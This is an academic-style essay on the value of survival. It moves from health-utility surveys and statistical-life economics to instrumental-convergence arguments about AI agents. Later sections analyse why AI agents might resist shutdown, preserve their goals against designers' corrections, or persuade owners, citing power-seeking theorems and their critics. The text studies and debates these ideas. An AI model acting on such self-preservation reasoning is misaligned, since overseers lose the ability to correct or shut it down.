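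The position of death also depends on how researchers ask. According to *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which introduced the England set, only 5.1% of the 3,125 states that the newer questionnaire can describe fall below 0, compared with over a third in the older set. Cheng and colleagues note that the older interviews used different procedures for states better and worse than dead, which made it doubtful that the numbers above and below 0 were comparable. A government-commissioned review also criticised some of the interviews behind the England set, though its findings are disputed. These surveys are good evidence that people rank some states below being dead, but much weaker evidence of how far below.

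Few people seem to refuse on principle to give up some length of life to avoid ill health. In the British survey behind *Development of the multi-attribute Adolescent Health Utility Measure (AHUM)*, one of 312 participants objected on religious grounds to giving up any time, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis. Two others rated some state as worse than being dead, and the researchers recorded those answers as 0. This was a single survey, so the true share of refusals could be quite different. The refusal is also ambiguous, because the participant might have given survival absolute priority, or might have thought it wrong to choose an earlier death but still been willing to take ordinary risks.

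People who are already seriously ill place death surprisingly high. Emily Rubin, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, and her colleagues interviewed 180 inpatients for *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). The patients were 60 or older, as The Pennsylvania Gazette reports, and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* gives the shares who rated three of the conditions as equal to death or worse:

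- incontinence of bowel and bladder, 68.9%;
- needing a breathing tube to live, 67.2%;
- needing care around the clock, 53.9%.

More than 70% thought that living in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

Taken at face value, the answers show that most of these patients did not give survival absolute priority, which would make every condition better than death. The answers don't rule out a fixed bonus for being alive, because a bad enough condition could outweigh it. But the interviews took place in one hospital and covered each condition on its own. Patients also didn't have to give anything up when they rated a condition. Someone who calls life on a breathing tube worse than death might still accept the tube if she needed it. In a time trade-off question, she would at least have to say how many years she would give up to avoid it.

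## Whether one's own life can be traded against other goods

In a time trade-off interview, people say how many years of life they would give up for better health. In daily life they also take small, less noticeable risks of death, often for very little, as when they drive across town to save a few dollars or cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. According to expected utility theory, anyone who knowingly does this puts a finite value on her own life.

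### A dollar and a small risk

The theory rests on a few axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, applies to any three outcomes that an agent ranks from best to worst. It requires that some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good for her as the middle one. Suppose a woman ranks three outcomes like this:

1. living with an extra dollar;
2. living without it;
3. dying.

Continuity implies that some risk of death greater than zero would exactly cancel the benefit of the dollar. If dying has utility 0, living without the dollar 1,000,000 and living with it 1,000,001, that risk is about one in a million. The many people who say they would never risk their lives for a dollar may have a noticeable risk in mind. Continuity only requires the acceptable risk to be greater than zero, so it could be as small as one in a trillion.

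We can also reason in the other direction. If she accepts a probability q of dying in return for a gain with utility g, then living is better for her than dying by at most

g × (1 − q) / q

If a person would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death to gain a dollar, her life is worth less than ten million times as much to her as that dollar. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* applies the same reasoning to what people would pay to avoid a risk. Someone who would give up everything above bare subsistence to avoid a small risk of death might place an infinite value on her life, but if the most she would pay is less than that, the value is finite.

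### Could survival still come first?

A woman who gives her survival absolute priority violates continuity, because she would refuse a dollar if taking it carried any risk of death, however small. She would also have to skip a concert if staying home were safer by one in a trillion. Other goods could affect her choice only when two acts carried exactly the same risk, which hardly ever happens.

She can't avoid this by giving death a utility of minus infinity. Every act carries some risk of death, so every act would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and driving with a seat belt would be no better than driving without one.

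She could point out that many ordinary risks help to keep her alive. Commuting is dangerous, but it lets her earn money for food and doctors, and someone who never got out of bed would not live long. So her priority allows some risks, but it requires her to choose her job, her friends and her holidays for safety alone, and it still rules out the concert unless going out somehow prolongs her life.

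A better defence is that her preferences are at least coherent. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2025) examines a similar doctrine, that any longer life is better than any shorter one, whatever the two lives contain. He acknowledges that this "lexical priority to longevity" is consistent with the formal structure of his own theory. A technical difficulty is that no utility function can represent the doctrine if lives can have any length within some range. Each length would need its own interval of the number line to hold the better and worse lives of that length, and these intervals could not overlap. Every interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many lengths. Still, this may show only that utility functions can't represent every coherent set of preferences.

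Adler's main reply is a principle he calls Downward Trade-offs, which holds that for any life and any longer lifespan, there is a possible life of that longer span that is equally good. He supports it by imagining a long life so empty that it is no better than never existing. We can then improve the contents of the long life if the shorter life is better, or worsen them if it is worse, until the two lives are equally good.

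A believer in priority would reject the starting point, because she thinks length alone makes the empty life better than nothing. She would find Adler's point about pain harder to answer. Extra years of nothing but horrible suffering would make a person's life worse on any plausible account of wellbeing. The hospital patients who rated some conditions as worse than death seem to agree.

She could retreat to the claim that longer is always better among lives without such suffering. Downward Trade-offs doesn't refute this weaker claim because, as Adler notes, the principle is compatible with a long life being so good that no life of some shorter length could match it, however wonderful. To rule out priority over risks, he also needs the principle of continuity applied to gambles over whole lives. He adopts it because his method of measuring wellbeing requires it, a reason that can't persuade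 anyone who already rejects continuity.

The best evidence against giving one's own life absolute priority over other goods is that almost nobody does. People take small risks for pleasures that do nothing to keep them alive, and most would not consider this a mistake even after thinking about it. Some may be ignoring the risks instead of weighing them, but someone who learned the exact odds of choking on a dessert would probably still eat it.

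### The value of a statistical life

If a life has a finite value in utility, we can work out how much money someone should pay for a slightly better chance of keeping it. Let π be her probability of surviving the year and w her wealth. Let L(w) be her utility if she lives with that wealth and D(w) her utility if she dies and leaves it behind. Her expected utility is

π × L(w) + (1 − π) × D(w)

Suppose she can pay a small amount m to raise her chance of survival by a small amount r. The benefit is r times the difference between living and dying, L(w) − D(w). The cost is m times the expected utility of a dollar, which is an average of what one more dollar is worth to her alive, L′(w), and dead, D′(w). She should be indifferent when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

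m / r = [L(w) − D(w)] / [π × L′(w) + (1 − π) × D′(w)]

Economists call this ratio the value of a statistical life. In an example from *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996), L(w) is 10 + 5 ln w, D(w) is ln w, her wealth is 50 and her risk of dying is 0.25. Living then gives her 25.65 more utility than dying. An extra unit of wealth adds 0.1 utility if she lives and 0.02 if she dies, for an average of 0.08 weighted by her risk. The value of a statistical life is 25.65 / 0.08, or about 321, which is more than six times her wealth.

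The figure of 321 is a rate for small changes in risk, so it doesn't matter that she can't pay that much. The rate falls for larger changes because each payment makes her poorer, and she then values her remaining money more. Pratt and Zeckhauser calculate that she would pay 15.7 to reduce her risk from 0.25 to 0.1875, a rate of about 251. She would pay about 36 to remove the risk entirely, a rate of only 145.

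Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by adding up what many people would each pay to avoid a small risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life in this example. Officials need such figures because, as Herz-Roiphe (2010) observes, most of the benefits of many regulations come from reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.2 million for 2023, about twice the $6.2 million it had used in 2011.

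People often take the value of a statistical life to be what a life is truly worth. *How to value a life*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, tries to correct this misunderstanding. The figure depends partly on income, so it may be higher for a rich woman than for a poor one even if both have equally good reasons to live. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* says that much of the hostility to the idea comes from its name, and suggests that economists speak instead of people's willingness to swap other goods and services for a "microrisk reduction".

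### Why nobody can buy the whole life at that price

Someone who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death would almost certainly refuse $10 million to be killed. The theory predicts this pattern, although it can look like a contradiction.

The American engineer Ronald Howard worked out how the price of a risk changes with its size. In 1980 he coined the term "micromort" for a one-in-a-million chance of dying (*The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*, Scientific American). Running a marathon carries a risk of about seven micromorts. Howard assumed that people use any money they receive to buy a fairly priced annuity, which raises their consumption by the same amount every year for life. *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* drops this assumption and lets people borrow and save, so their consumption can vary. In *On fates comparable to death* (1984),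 Howard extended his approach to extreme disability.

A simple example in the spirit of Howard's analysis uses the formula for consumption from Hall and Jones. Let a year in which someone consumes c be worth 1 − 1/c, and let being dead be worth 0. She now consumes 2 units a year, so each year is worth 0.5. If she accepts an immediate risk p of dying, she needs a new level of consumption c* that satisfies

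(1 − p) × (1 − 1/c*) = 0.5

| Immediate risk of death | Extra consumption she needs each year | Extra consumption divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 10 |
| 49% | 49 | 100 |
| 50% or more | No amount is enough | None |

For small risks, the price is proportional to the risk, at a rate of 2 units of consumption a year. If she expects to live another forty years and there is no interest, an annuity of 2 units costs 80. This is her small-risk value of life, and her price for a micromort is a millionth of that. At larger risks, the price rises much faster than the risk. At a 50% risk, no sum would be enough, because even a year of unlimited wealth is worth less than 1 to her, and half of that is less than the 0.5 she already has.

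She would not agree to be killed for all the money in the world, even though her life has finite utility, because money can improve her life only so much and is no use to her if she dies. The offer would tempt her only if it included something else she cared about enough, such as her child's life.

The woman in Pratt and Zeckhauser's example would pay 49.7 of her 50 units of wealth to escape certain death, far less than the 321 at which she values a statistical life. When death is nearly certain, what someone would pay to live is limited by her wealth, but there may be no amount she would accept to die.

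Broome thinks this causes trouble for public policy. Suppose a project will kill one of 100,000 people, and each of them would accept the risk for $100. A planner who doesn't know who will die can compensate them all for $10 million. If he knew the victim's name, no payment to her might be enough, although the project and the death would be the same. Broome objects that a planner's ignorance shouldn't make a death acceptable. The objection is much weaker when a person decides about her own life, because she doesn't know whether she will be the one to die and has to choose on the probabilities she has.

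### Paying to remove a bullet

The formula for the value of a statistical life has another surprising implication, which the economist Richard Zeckhauser turned into a puzzle. Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Should she pay more to remove one bullet when it is the only one, or when there are four?

Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet. But suppose she has no heirs, so money has no value to her after she dies, and that her utility is equal to her wealth if she lives and 0 if she dies. With one bullet, her expected utility is 5/6 of her wealth w. If she pays m to remove it, she lives for certain with w − m. The most she should pay is given by

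5/6 × w = w − m, so m = w/6

With four bullets, her chance of surviving is 2/6. Paying to remove one raises it to 3/6, so

2/6 × w = 3/6 × (w − m), so m = w/3

Each payment buys the same one-in-six reduction in her risk of death, but she should pay twice as much when there are four bullets, because three would remain and she would have a 50% chance of dying anyway and never missing the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Under the same assumptions, as the number of bullets rises from one to six, removing one is worth 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and then all of her wealth. These fractions assume that her utility equals her wealth, which implies that being alive and penniless is no better than being dead. But she should pay more in the four-bullet case under any utility function that rises with wealth while she lives and is 0 when she is dead.

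Landsburg (2011), in *Another Rationality Test*, gives an argument without algebra for a slightly different version. He compares removing both of two bullets with removing one of four, and argues in three steps that they are worth the same:

1. Removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun removes a one-in-three risk of death. So does removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, so the two should be worth the same.
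2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that her captors will execute her first, and otherwise she plays with the three-chamber gun. If they execute her, it makes no difference what she agreed to pay. She should therefore offer the same amount as before.
3. A six-chamber gun with four bullets is the same gamble. Half the time one of the three bullets she can't remove will kill her, and otherwise she faces three chambers with one bullet.

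Landsburg admits that his first answers failed this test. The controversial step is the second, which relies on the principle that someone's choice between two options shouldn't depend on the chance that something else will happen whichever one they pick. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted the result and blamed people's reluctance on a failure of nerve.

Others think that escaping danger completely is worth something in itself. A woman who removes the only bullet can stop being afraid before anyone pulls the trigger, but if three bullets remain, she still has to go through the ordeal. If she cares about this difference, the outcomes should include it, and she may then reasonably pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. This defends many people's answer without giving up expected utility, but it wouldn't apply if the shot followed the choice too quickly for her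 to feel relief.

### When there are heirs

A commenter on Landsburg's post objected that plenty of rational people write wills. The puzzle explicitly excludes heirs, so the objection doesn't refute the argument, but it limits how many people the answer applies to.

Suppose a person has 60 units of wealth, and living adds another 60 to her utility however much she owns. Each unit of wealth adds 1 to her utility if she lives. Its value if she dies depends on how much she cares about her heirs and how much they need the money.

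| Value of a unit of wealth if she dies | She would pay to go from one bullet to none | She would pay to go from four bullets to three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4 |

If money matters to her equally whether she lives or dies, removing each bullet is worth the same to her. People often reach this answer by mistake in the original puzzle because they subtract the whole payment from her expected utility without allowing for the chance that she will be dead. If her heirs would need the money more after her death, the usual intuition is correct and she should pay more to remove the only bullet.

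That last row is plausible. A parent's death may leave her children without her earnings, so they need her savings more. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that the effect can reverse in this way if the person cares about her heirs and much of her wealth is in forms she can't leave them, such as future salary.

Breyer and Felder also find that the dead-anyway effect can persist for a different reason when a person has no heirs. If she can buy a fair annuity, she can trade the money she would have left at death for more money if she lives. The lower her chance of survival, the more the annuity pays survivors. Because she would be richer if she lived, each dollar would matter less to her, so she will pay more for safety. They describe the evidence on actual behaviour as inconclusive. In a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges, people mostly offered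 more when the starting risk was lower, the opposite of what the effect predicts.

Even where the effect is rational for the person in danger, it is a bad guide for public spending. Her money loses its value to her when she dies, but *Willingness to pay, death, wealth, and damages* points out that other people can still use it. Pratt and Zeckhauser would therefore remove the effect from the figures that governments use. Otherwise a health service would spend too much on patients in grave danger and too little on preventing small risks to many people.

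### Living forever or dying at once

These examples concern how much someone should give up to reduce a risk of death. In *The Immortal Dilemma*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers accepting a risk of death for a chance at a much longer life. A person who takes his gamble will live forever at her current age with probability p, and will otherwise die instantly and painlessly. Caplan asks how high p must be before she should accept.

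Suppose someone who would otherwise live another forty years is offered a gamble between living forever and dying now. Each year of life is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. If the values of the years add up, living forever has infinite utility, and she should accept the gamble at any probability of immortality above 0. This violates continuity, as absolute priority for survival does, but in the opposite direction. Continuity requires some gamble between immortality and death to be exactly as good as her ordinary life, which falls between the two in value. No gamble is, because any chance of immortality makes it better than her ordinary life, and without that chance it is just death, which is worse.

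The problem also arises with finite lifespans. If she is offered a million years instead, every utility is finite, so continuity holds. The gamble is then better than her ordinary life if p is above 40 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 25,000, so she should accept a 99.99% chance of immediate death. If her utility is unbounded, meaning that enough extra years can raise it above any level, then for any p above zero, some length of life would make the gamble worth taking.

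Caplan says he couldn't easily accept a p below 1/3, and wouldn't be enthusiastic even at 1/2. His main reason is that the people he cares about would lose much more from his instant death than they would gain from his immortality. This is a good reason to want better odds, but if his utility is unbounded and their loss has a finite weight in it, enough extra years would outweigh that loss. He adds that he would hesitate even if completely selfish.

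He could instead deny that extra years keep adding the same amount. Williams would say that they eventually become tedious. Ponthiere reports in *Lifetime Well-Being* that most economic studies treat lifetime wellbeing as a discounted sum, in which later years count for less. If the first year is worth 1 and each later year is worth 1% less than the one before, living forever is worth 100 and the next forty years are worth about 33. The gamble is then worth accepting only if p is above roughly 0.33, which is very close to Caplan's figure. But his figure doesn't show that he discounts his future at 1%, since several other assumptions would produce it too.

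Discounting works here because it puts a ceiling on the value of a life, but any ceiling creates a problem of its own. Suppose a woman with the same 1% discount rate is already certain to live another thousand years. Those years are worth 99.996 out of a possible 100, so she would refuse even a 1-in-20,000 risk of immediate death in exchange for living forever. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call agents "reckless" if they will stake almost everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, and "timid" if they pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny risk. They also discuss avoiding both recklessness and timidity by giving up transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, but are not inclined to do so.

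## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to survive

The person who takes Caplan's gamble wants extra years because she expects to enjoy them. An agent that enjoyed nothing could still want extra years if it had work to do. Survival is the usual first example of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different ends want some of the same means. If survival is such a means, an agent that placed no terminal value on its own life would usually protect it anyway.

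### Staying around to do the work

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for this in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have certain basic drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill out their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

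Bostrom's own argument is short:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many scenarios, if the agent is still around later, it can do things that raise the chance of achieving the goal.
3. So it has a reason now to try to be around later.

He limits this to goals that extend into the future, since a wish that Napoleon had won at Waterloo gives no reason to survive. An agent that didn't care about survival for its own sake would still care about it as a means, but only "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He expects many intelligent agents, but not all, to pursue such means. He adds that their behaviour may be hard to predict, because they may find ways of pursuing these means that nobody else has thought of. He thinks people usually value survival as a final goal, not only as a means.

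### Counting goals

Bostrom also holds that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, so his argument has to work for nearly every kind of goal. We need a way of counting goals to say how many of them give an agent a reason to survive.

Suppose an agent can stay on or shut down. If it stays on, it can bring about any one of three final outcomes, A, B or C. If it shuts down, the result is always D. We know nothing about its goals, so we pick a utility for each outcome independently and at random from the same continuous range. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of them require staying on, so the agent has a 3/4 chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, the chance would be 99%.

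Any four different utilities, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. D gets the highest utility in only 6 of these, and the other 18 favour staying on.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of reshuffling to prove much more general results. The agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts optimally. One result compares ending up in one particular state with ending up anywhere else the agent could settle, if it maximises its average reward over an endless future. Whatever the initial rewards, at least as many reshufflings favour ending up elsewhere as favour that one state.

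An agent may still pass through a state it has no reason to stay in, as a robot may cross the middle of a room on its way to somewhere better. But it can't pass through shutdown on the way to anything else, so an agent that doesn't want to end up shut down has to avoid shutdown entirely. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player about to run into a ghost could still reach thousands of endings by turning round. Turner and colleagues conclude that most ways of rewarding the player would favour turning round, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

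The agent's patience matters too. Suppose that, in the small case, an agent that stays on must spend one step in a waiting room before it can choose between A, B and C. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares the waiting room with D, and each is equally likely to be better. The chance that staying on is better returns to 3/4 only if the agent cares enough about later rewards.

If an agent's goals are random, with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of A, B and C averages 0.75 and D averages 0.5, so the total value of the agent's life averages 0.25. For one agent in four, it is negative. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the average an agent could achieve from a given position across many goals. But a high average can come from large gains on a few goals, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which most goals are better achieved without seeking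 power.

### Doing nothing as a survivor

Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that theorems like these assume too much about what agents want and which choices they face. He gives a simpler argument that works for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes. Once an agent is dead, it can't affect anything, so it faces a single set of probabilities over outcomes. If it survives, it could normally keep those probabilities by doing nothing, and it would also have other options.

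In the small case, this adds D to the outcomes an agent can bring about by staying on. Three in four agents still prefer to stay on, the rest are now indifferent, and none prefers to shut down.

Death usually leaves several outcomes possible, which makes the argument stronger. Suppose that if an agent dies, A, B and C will each happen with probability 1/3. If it lives, it can raise the probability of whichever it likes best to 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three now does better by living, but the gain may be small. For an agent that gives A a utility of 1 and the others 0, living raises expected utility by only 0.4 − 0.333, or about 0.067. It would accept only a small risk or sacrifice to survive.

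Tarsney admits that the argument idealises a little, because a survivor can't always copy the effects of its death by doing nothing. If the mother in front of the truck does nothing, she lives and her son dies. A deposed king may cause a civil war just by being alive, even if he stays quietly at home, because his supporters will fight to restore him. In such cases, death makes something possible that survival rules out, and whether the agent has reason to live depends on how much it wants that thing.

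### From a reason to a decision

An agent can have a reason to survive without having enough reason to do what survival requires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He thinks people often assume that if something would be useful to an agent, the agent will pursue it.

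The small case shows how much this can matter. Let utilities again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with D available only by shutting down, and suppose that staying on costs the agent c whichever outcome it then chooses. The chance that it prefers to stay on is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

| Cost of staying on | Chance that the agent prefers to stay on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

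If staying on lowers an agent's utility by a quarter of the distance between the worst and best possible utilities, random goals no longer favour survival. Someone might reply that a very intelligent agent could protect itself with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The table also relies on an assumption about desires, namely that every agent minds the effort of staying on equally.

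The odds also depend on the choice the agent faces. If staying on gives it A, B or C at random, it has to compare the average of their utilities with the utility of D, and the chance that it prefers to stay on is only 1/2. The chance is also 1/2 if shutting down leaves as many outcomes open as staying on does. For example, the agent might be able to choose which of three successors gets its notes, and each would use them differently.

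Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival. Keeping more choices open will often mean staying alive, but he insists that the two only sometimes coincide.

Leaving less to chance can even favour shutting down. Suppose shutting down has one certain result, while each of two plans for staying on is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If all five utilities are drawn from the same bell curve, shutting down is the best option about 37% of the time, and each plan about 32%. Averaging two outcomes pulls a plan's expected utility towards the middle, so the certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The agent still prefers to stay on 63% of the time, but only because it has two plans for doing so.

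How an agent's desires are spread across outcomes also matters. Tarsney distinguishes easy-to-please agents, which find most outcomes close to ideal, from hard-to-please agents, which find most close to worthless. Easy-to-please agents mainly want protection against a few bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents mainly want to make a few good ones more likely. He proves that for some pairs of situations, no ranking by power predicts which one an agent with random goals would choose unless we know more about how its goals arose.

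Adding some danger to the small case shows the difference. Suppose that an agent that stays on has a 20% chance of an accident with outcome E, and otherwise chooses among A, B and C. An easily pleased agent gives one of the five outcomes utility 0 and the rest 1, while an agent that is hard to please gives one utility 1 and the rest 0. In both cases, the exceptional outcome is equally likely to be any of the five.

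| Agent | Prefers to stay on | Prefers to shut down | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Hard to please | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 | None |

The easily pleased agents have little to gain from more control, so even a modest risk can cancel the advantage of staying alive.

Real goals aren't a random sample. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every reshuffling equally ignores what we know about where goals come from, since people who design AI systems usually try to give them good ones. Natural selection and upbringing likewise shape people's goals. For a particular person, it is better to work out the value of survival from what she wants, as we did for the novelist.

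David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity by seeking power needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Tarsney would reply that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is anywhere near that high, since he leaves open what goals such agents will have.

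That dispute is about what AI systems are likely to do. The claim that most goals give an agent some reason to survive is much weaker. Tarsney's argument supports it in cases where the agent, if it survived, could bring about the same effects its death would have had, but it doesn't follow that the reason is strong.

### Agents with no reason to survive

Even after an agent achieves its goal, it may have a reason to survive. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips, and points out that it might keep checking them once they are made. It can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so another check is worth running as long as it has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do.

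Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 0.001 chance that something is wrong with the paperclips. Each test finds nine-tenths of the mistakes that earlier tests missed, and the agent can then fix them. The first test adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, the second adds 0.00009, and the third adds 0.000009. If running each test also lowers expected utility by 0.00005, the agent should run two and then has no reason to survive. An agent that has finished its goal can therefore still have some reason to survive, but a tiny loss is enough to outweigh it.

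An agent may also have no reason to survive if something else will pursue its goal equally well, as in the earlier example where an equally able successor reduced the derived value of an agent's life to 0. Bostrom thinks this could be common among software agents, which can move to new hardware or make exact copies of themselves. He suggests that if such agents could also swap memories and skills, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or personalities.

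A copy doesn't always make the original worthless, though. Suppose each copy has an independent 0.9 chance of lasting long enough to finish the job, and only one needs to. Deleting the only copy reduces the chance of success from 0.9 to 0. Deleting one of two reduces it from 0.99 to 0.9, and deleting one of three reduces it from 0.999 to 0.99. Each extra copy divides the loss from deleting one by ten, but the loss never reaches zero.

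Finally, an agent's goal may include its own death or shutdown. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill herself and who can do so immediately. Her goal then gives her a reason not to survive. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss artificial agents with a goal of this kind in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*.

It matters in Gallow's example that the agent can act on its goal straight away. Suppose an agent wants to be off for good. If it shuts down today, there is a 50% chance that its owners will restart it, but if it first spends a week persuading them to scrap it, the chance falls to 10%. It then has a reason to survive the week. Survival can also be a means to a particular kind of death, so a warrior who wants to die in battle has a reason to recover from pneumonia.

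### Keeping one's life and keeping one's goals

Survival helps an agent achieve its present goals only if it will still be pursuing them. The novelist's book added 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the value of her life. Suppose 0.5 was her chance of finishing it if she kept wanting to, and there is a 20% chance she will lose interest. The book then adds only 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4.

For this reason, Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival as an instrumental aim. An agent's original goal may still be achieved if the agent dies and leaves a faithful copy, but probably won't be if the agent lives and comes to want something else. He allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, because others care what its goals are, or because it wants to become more compassionate. Or it might drop a goal that takes up a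 lot of memory and will almost never affect its choices. People also choose to change what they value. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out when an agent would preserve its goals. They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its interface. The bug lets it type a certain command to rewrite its own utility function so that everything gets the highest possible score of 1.

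Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, and that the program currently wins 60% of its games. After the rewrite it would no longer care how it played, and would win only 10%. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future:

| How the program evaluates future games | Average if it changes nothing | Average if it rewrites its utility function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
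| By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | To rewrite |
| By its present one, ignoring the effect on its play | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| By its present one, allowing for the effect on its play | 0.6 | 0.1 | To change nothing |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. Omohundro's claim that intelligent agents will preserve their goals therefore holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing their goals and judge those effects by their current goals. Such agents would also resist their designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal.

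A program that rewrote its utility function could survive without its original goal. Everitt and colleagues fear that it might then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, but they say it might instead not care whether anyone shut it down. Which of these happens may depend on whether its new utility function scores being dead as 0 or as 1.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Someone who simply loses interest in a goal shows why timing might be a problem. He studies Greek on Monday because he wants to learn it, and stops on Tuesday because he no longer does. He never neglects the means to a goal he has at the time, so it's hard to say when he was irrational.

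It would be different if he took a pill on Monday evening, knowing it would remove his wish to learn Greek. He still has the wish when he swallows the pill, and taking it makes him less likely ever to learn the language. An agent that judges the future by its present goals would refuse the pill unless it brought some other benefit.

A defender of the timing problem could say that judging the future in this way goes beyond instrumental rationality. Perhaps the man wants to learn Greek only for as long as he keeps wanting to, in which case the pill frustrates nothing. Some wishes are like that, including those behind many hobbies. But a mother who wants her child to thrive in twenty years usually wants this whether or not she will still care by then. What she wants now would give her a strong reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to the child.

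## Whether behaviour can show that survival is valued for itself

An agent that values being alive for itself and an agent that wants to live to finish a book will both step out of the way of a truck. The novelist's life was worth 7 to her: 2 for being alive as such and 5 for her child and her book. If her neighbour values being alive as such at 7 and cares about nothing else, the treatment that raised the novelist's chance of survival by 0.6 is worth 4.2 to each of them. The two women will behave identically in any choice that changes only their chances of survival.

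Computer scientists have studied this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why it can fail. Sometimes two sets of rewards express the same preferences in different ways, as when one counts in dollars and the other in cents. No experiment could tell them apart, and the difference doesn't matter. In other cases the preferences differ, but the agent's situation gives it no chance to show this. The novelist and her neighbour are an example of the second kind, so putting them in a different situation could help to tell their preferences apart.

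### A penalty for dying that changes nothing

A difference in how rewards are assigned can easily look like a difference in how much an agent minds dying. A clear example comes from reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how shaping went wrong with a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

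Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. These additions never change which ways of behaving are best, whatever the environment. Any other addition can change them in some environment, apart from the familiar rescaling of all rewards.

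Suppose γ is 0.9, being alive has a potential of 10, and being dead has a potential of 0. Each step the agent survives adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to its reward. Dying adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, and later steps add nothing.

These charges come to the same total however long it lives. If it lives forever, it loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If it dies at once, it also loses 10. If it lives for two steps and then dies, it loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10, which is 10 again. Suppose it originally received 0.6 for each step alive and 0 once dead:

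| Rewards | Living forever | Dying at once | Value of its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| With both charges | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| With only the charge for living | −4 | 0 | −4 |

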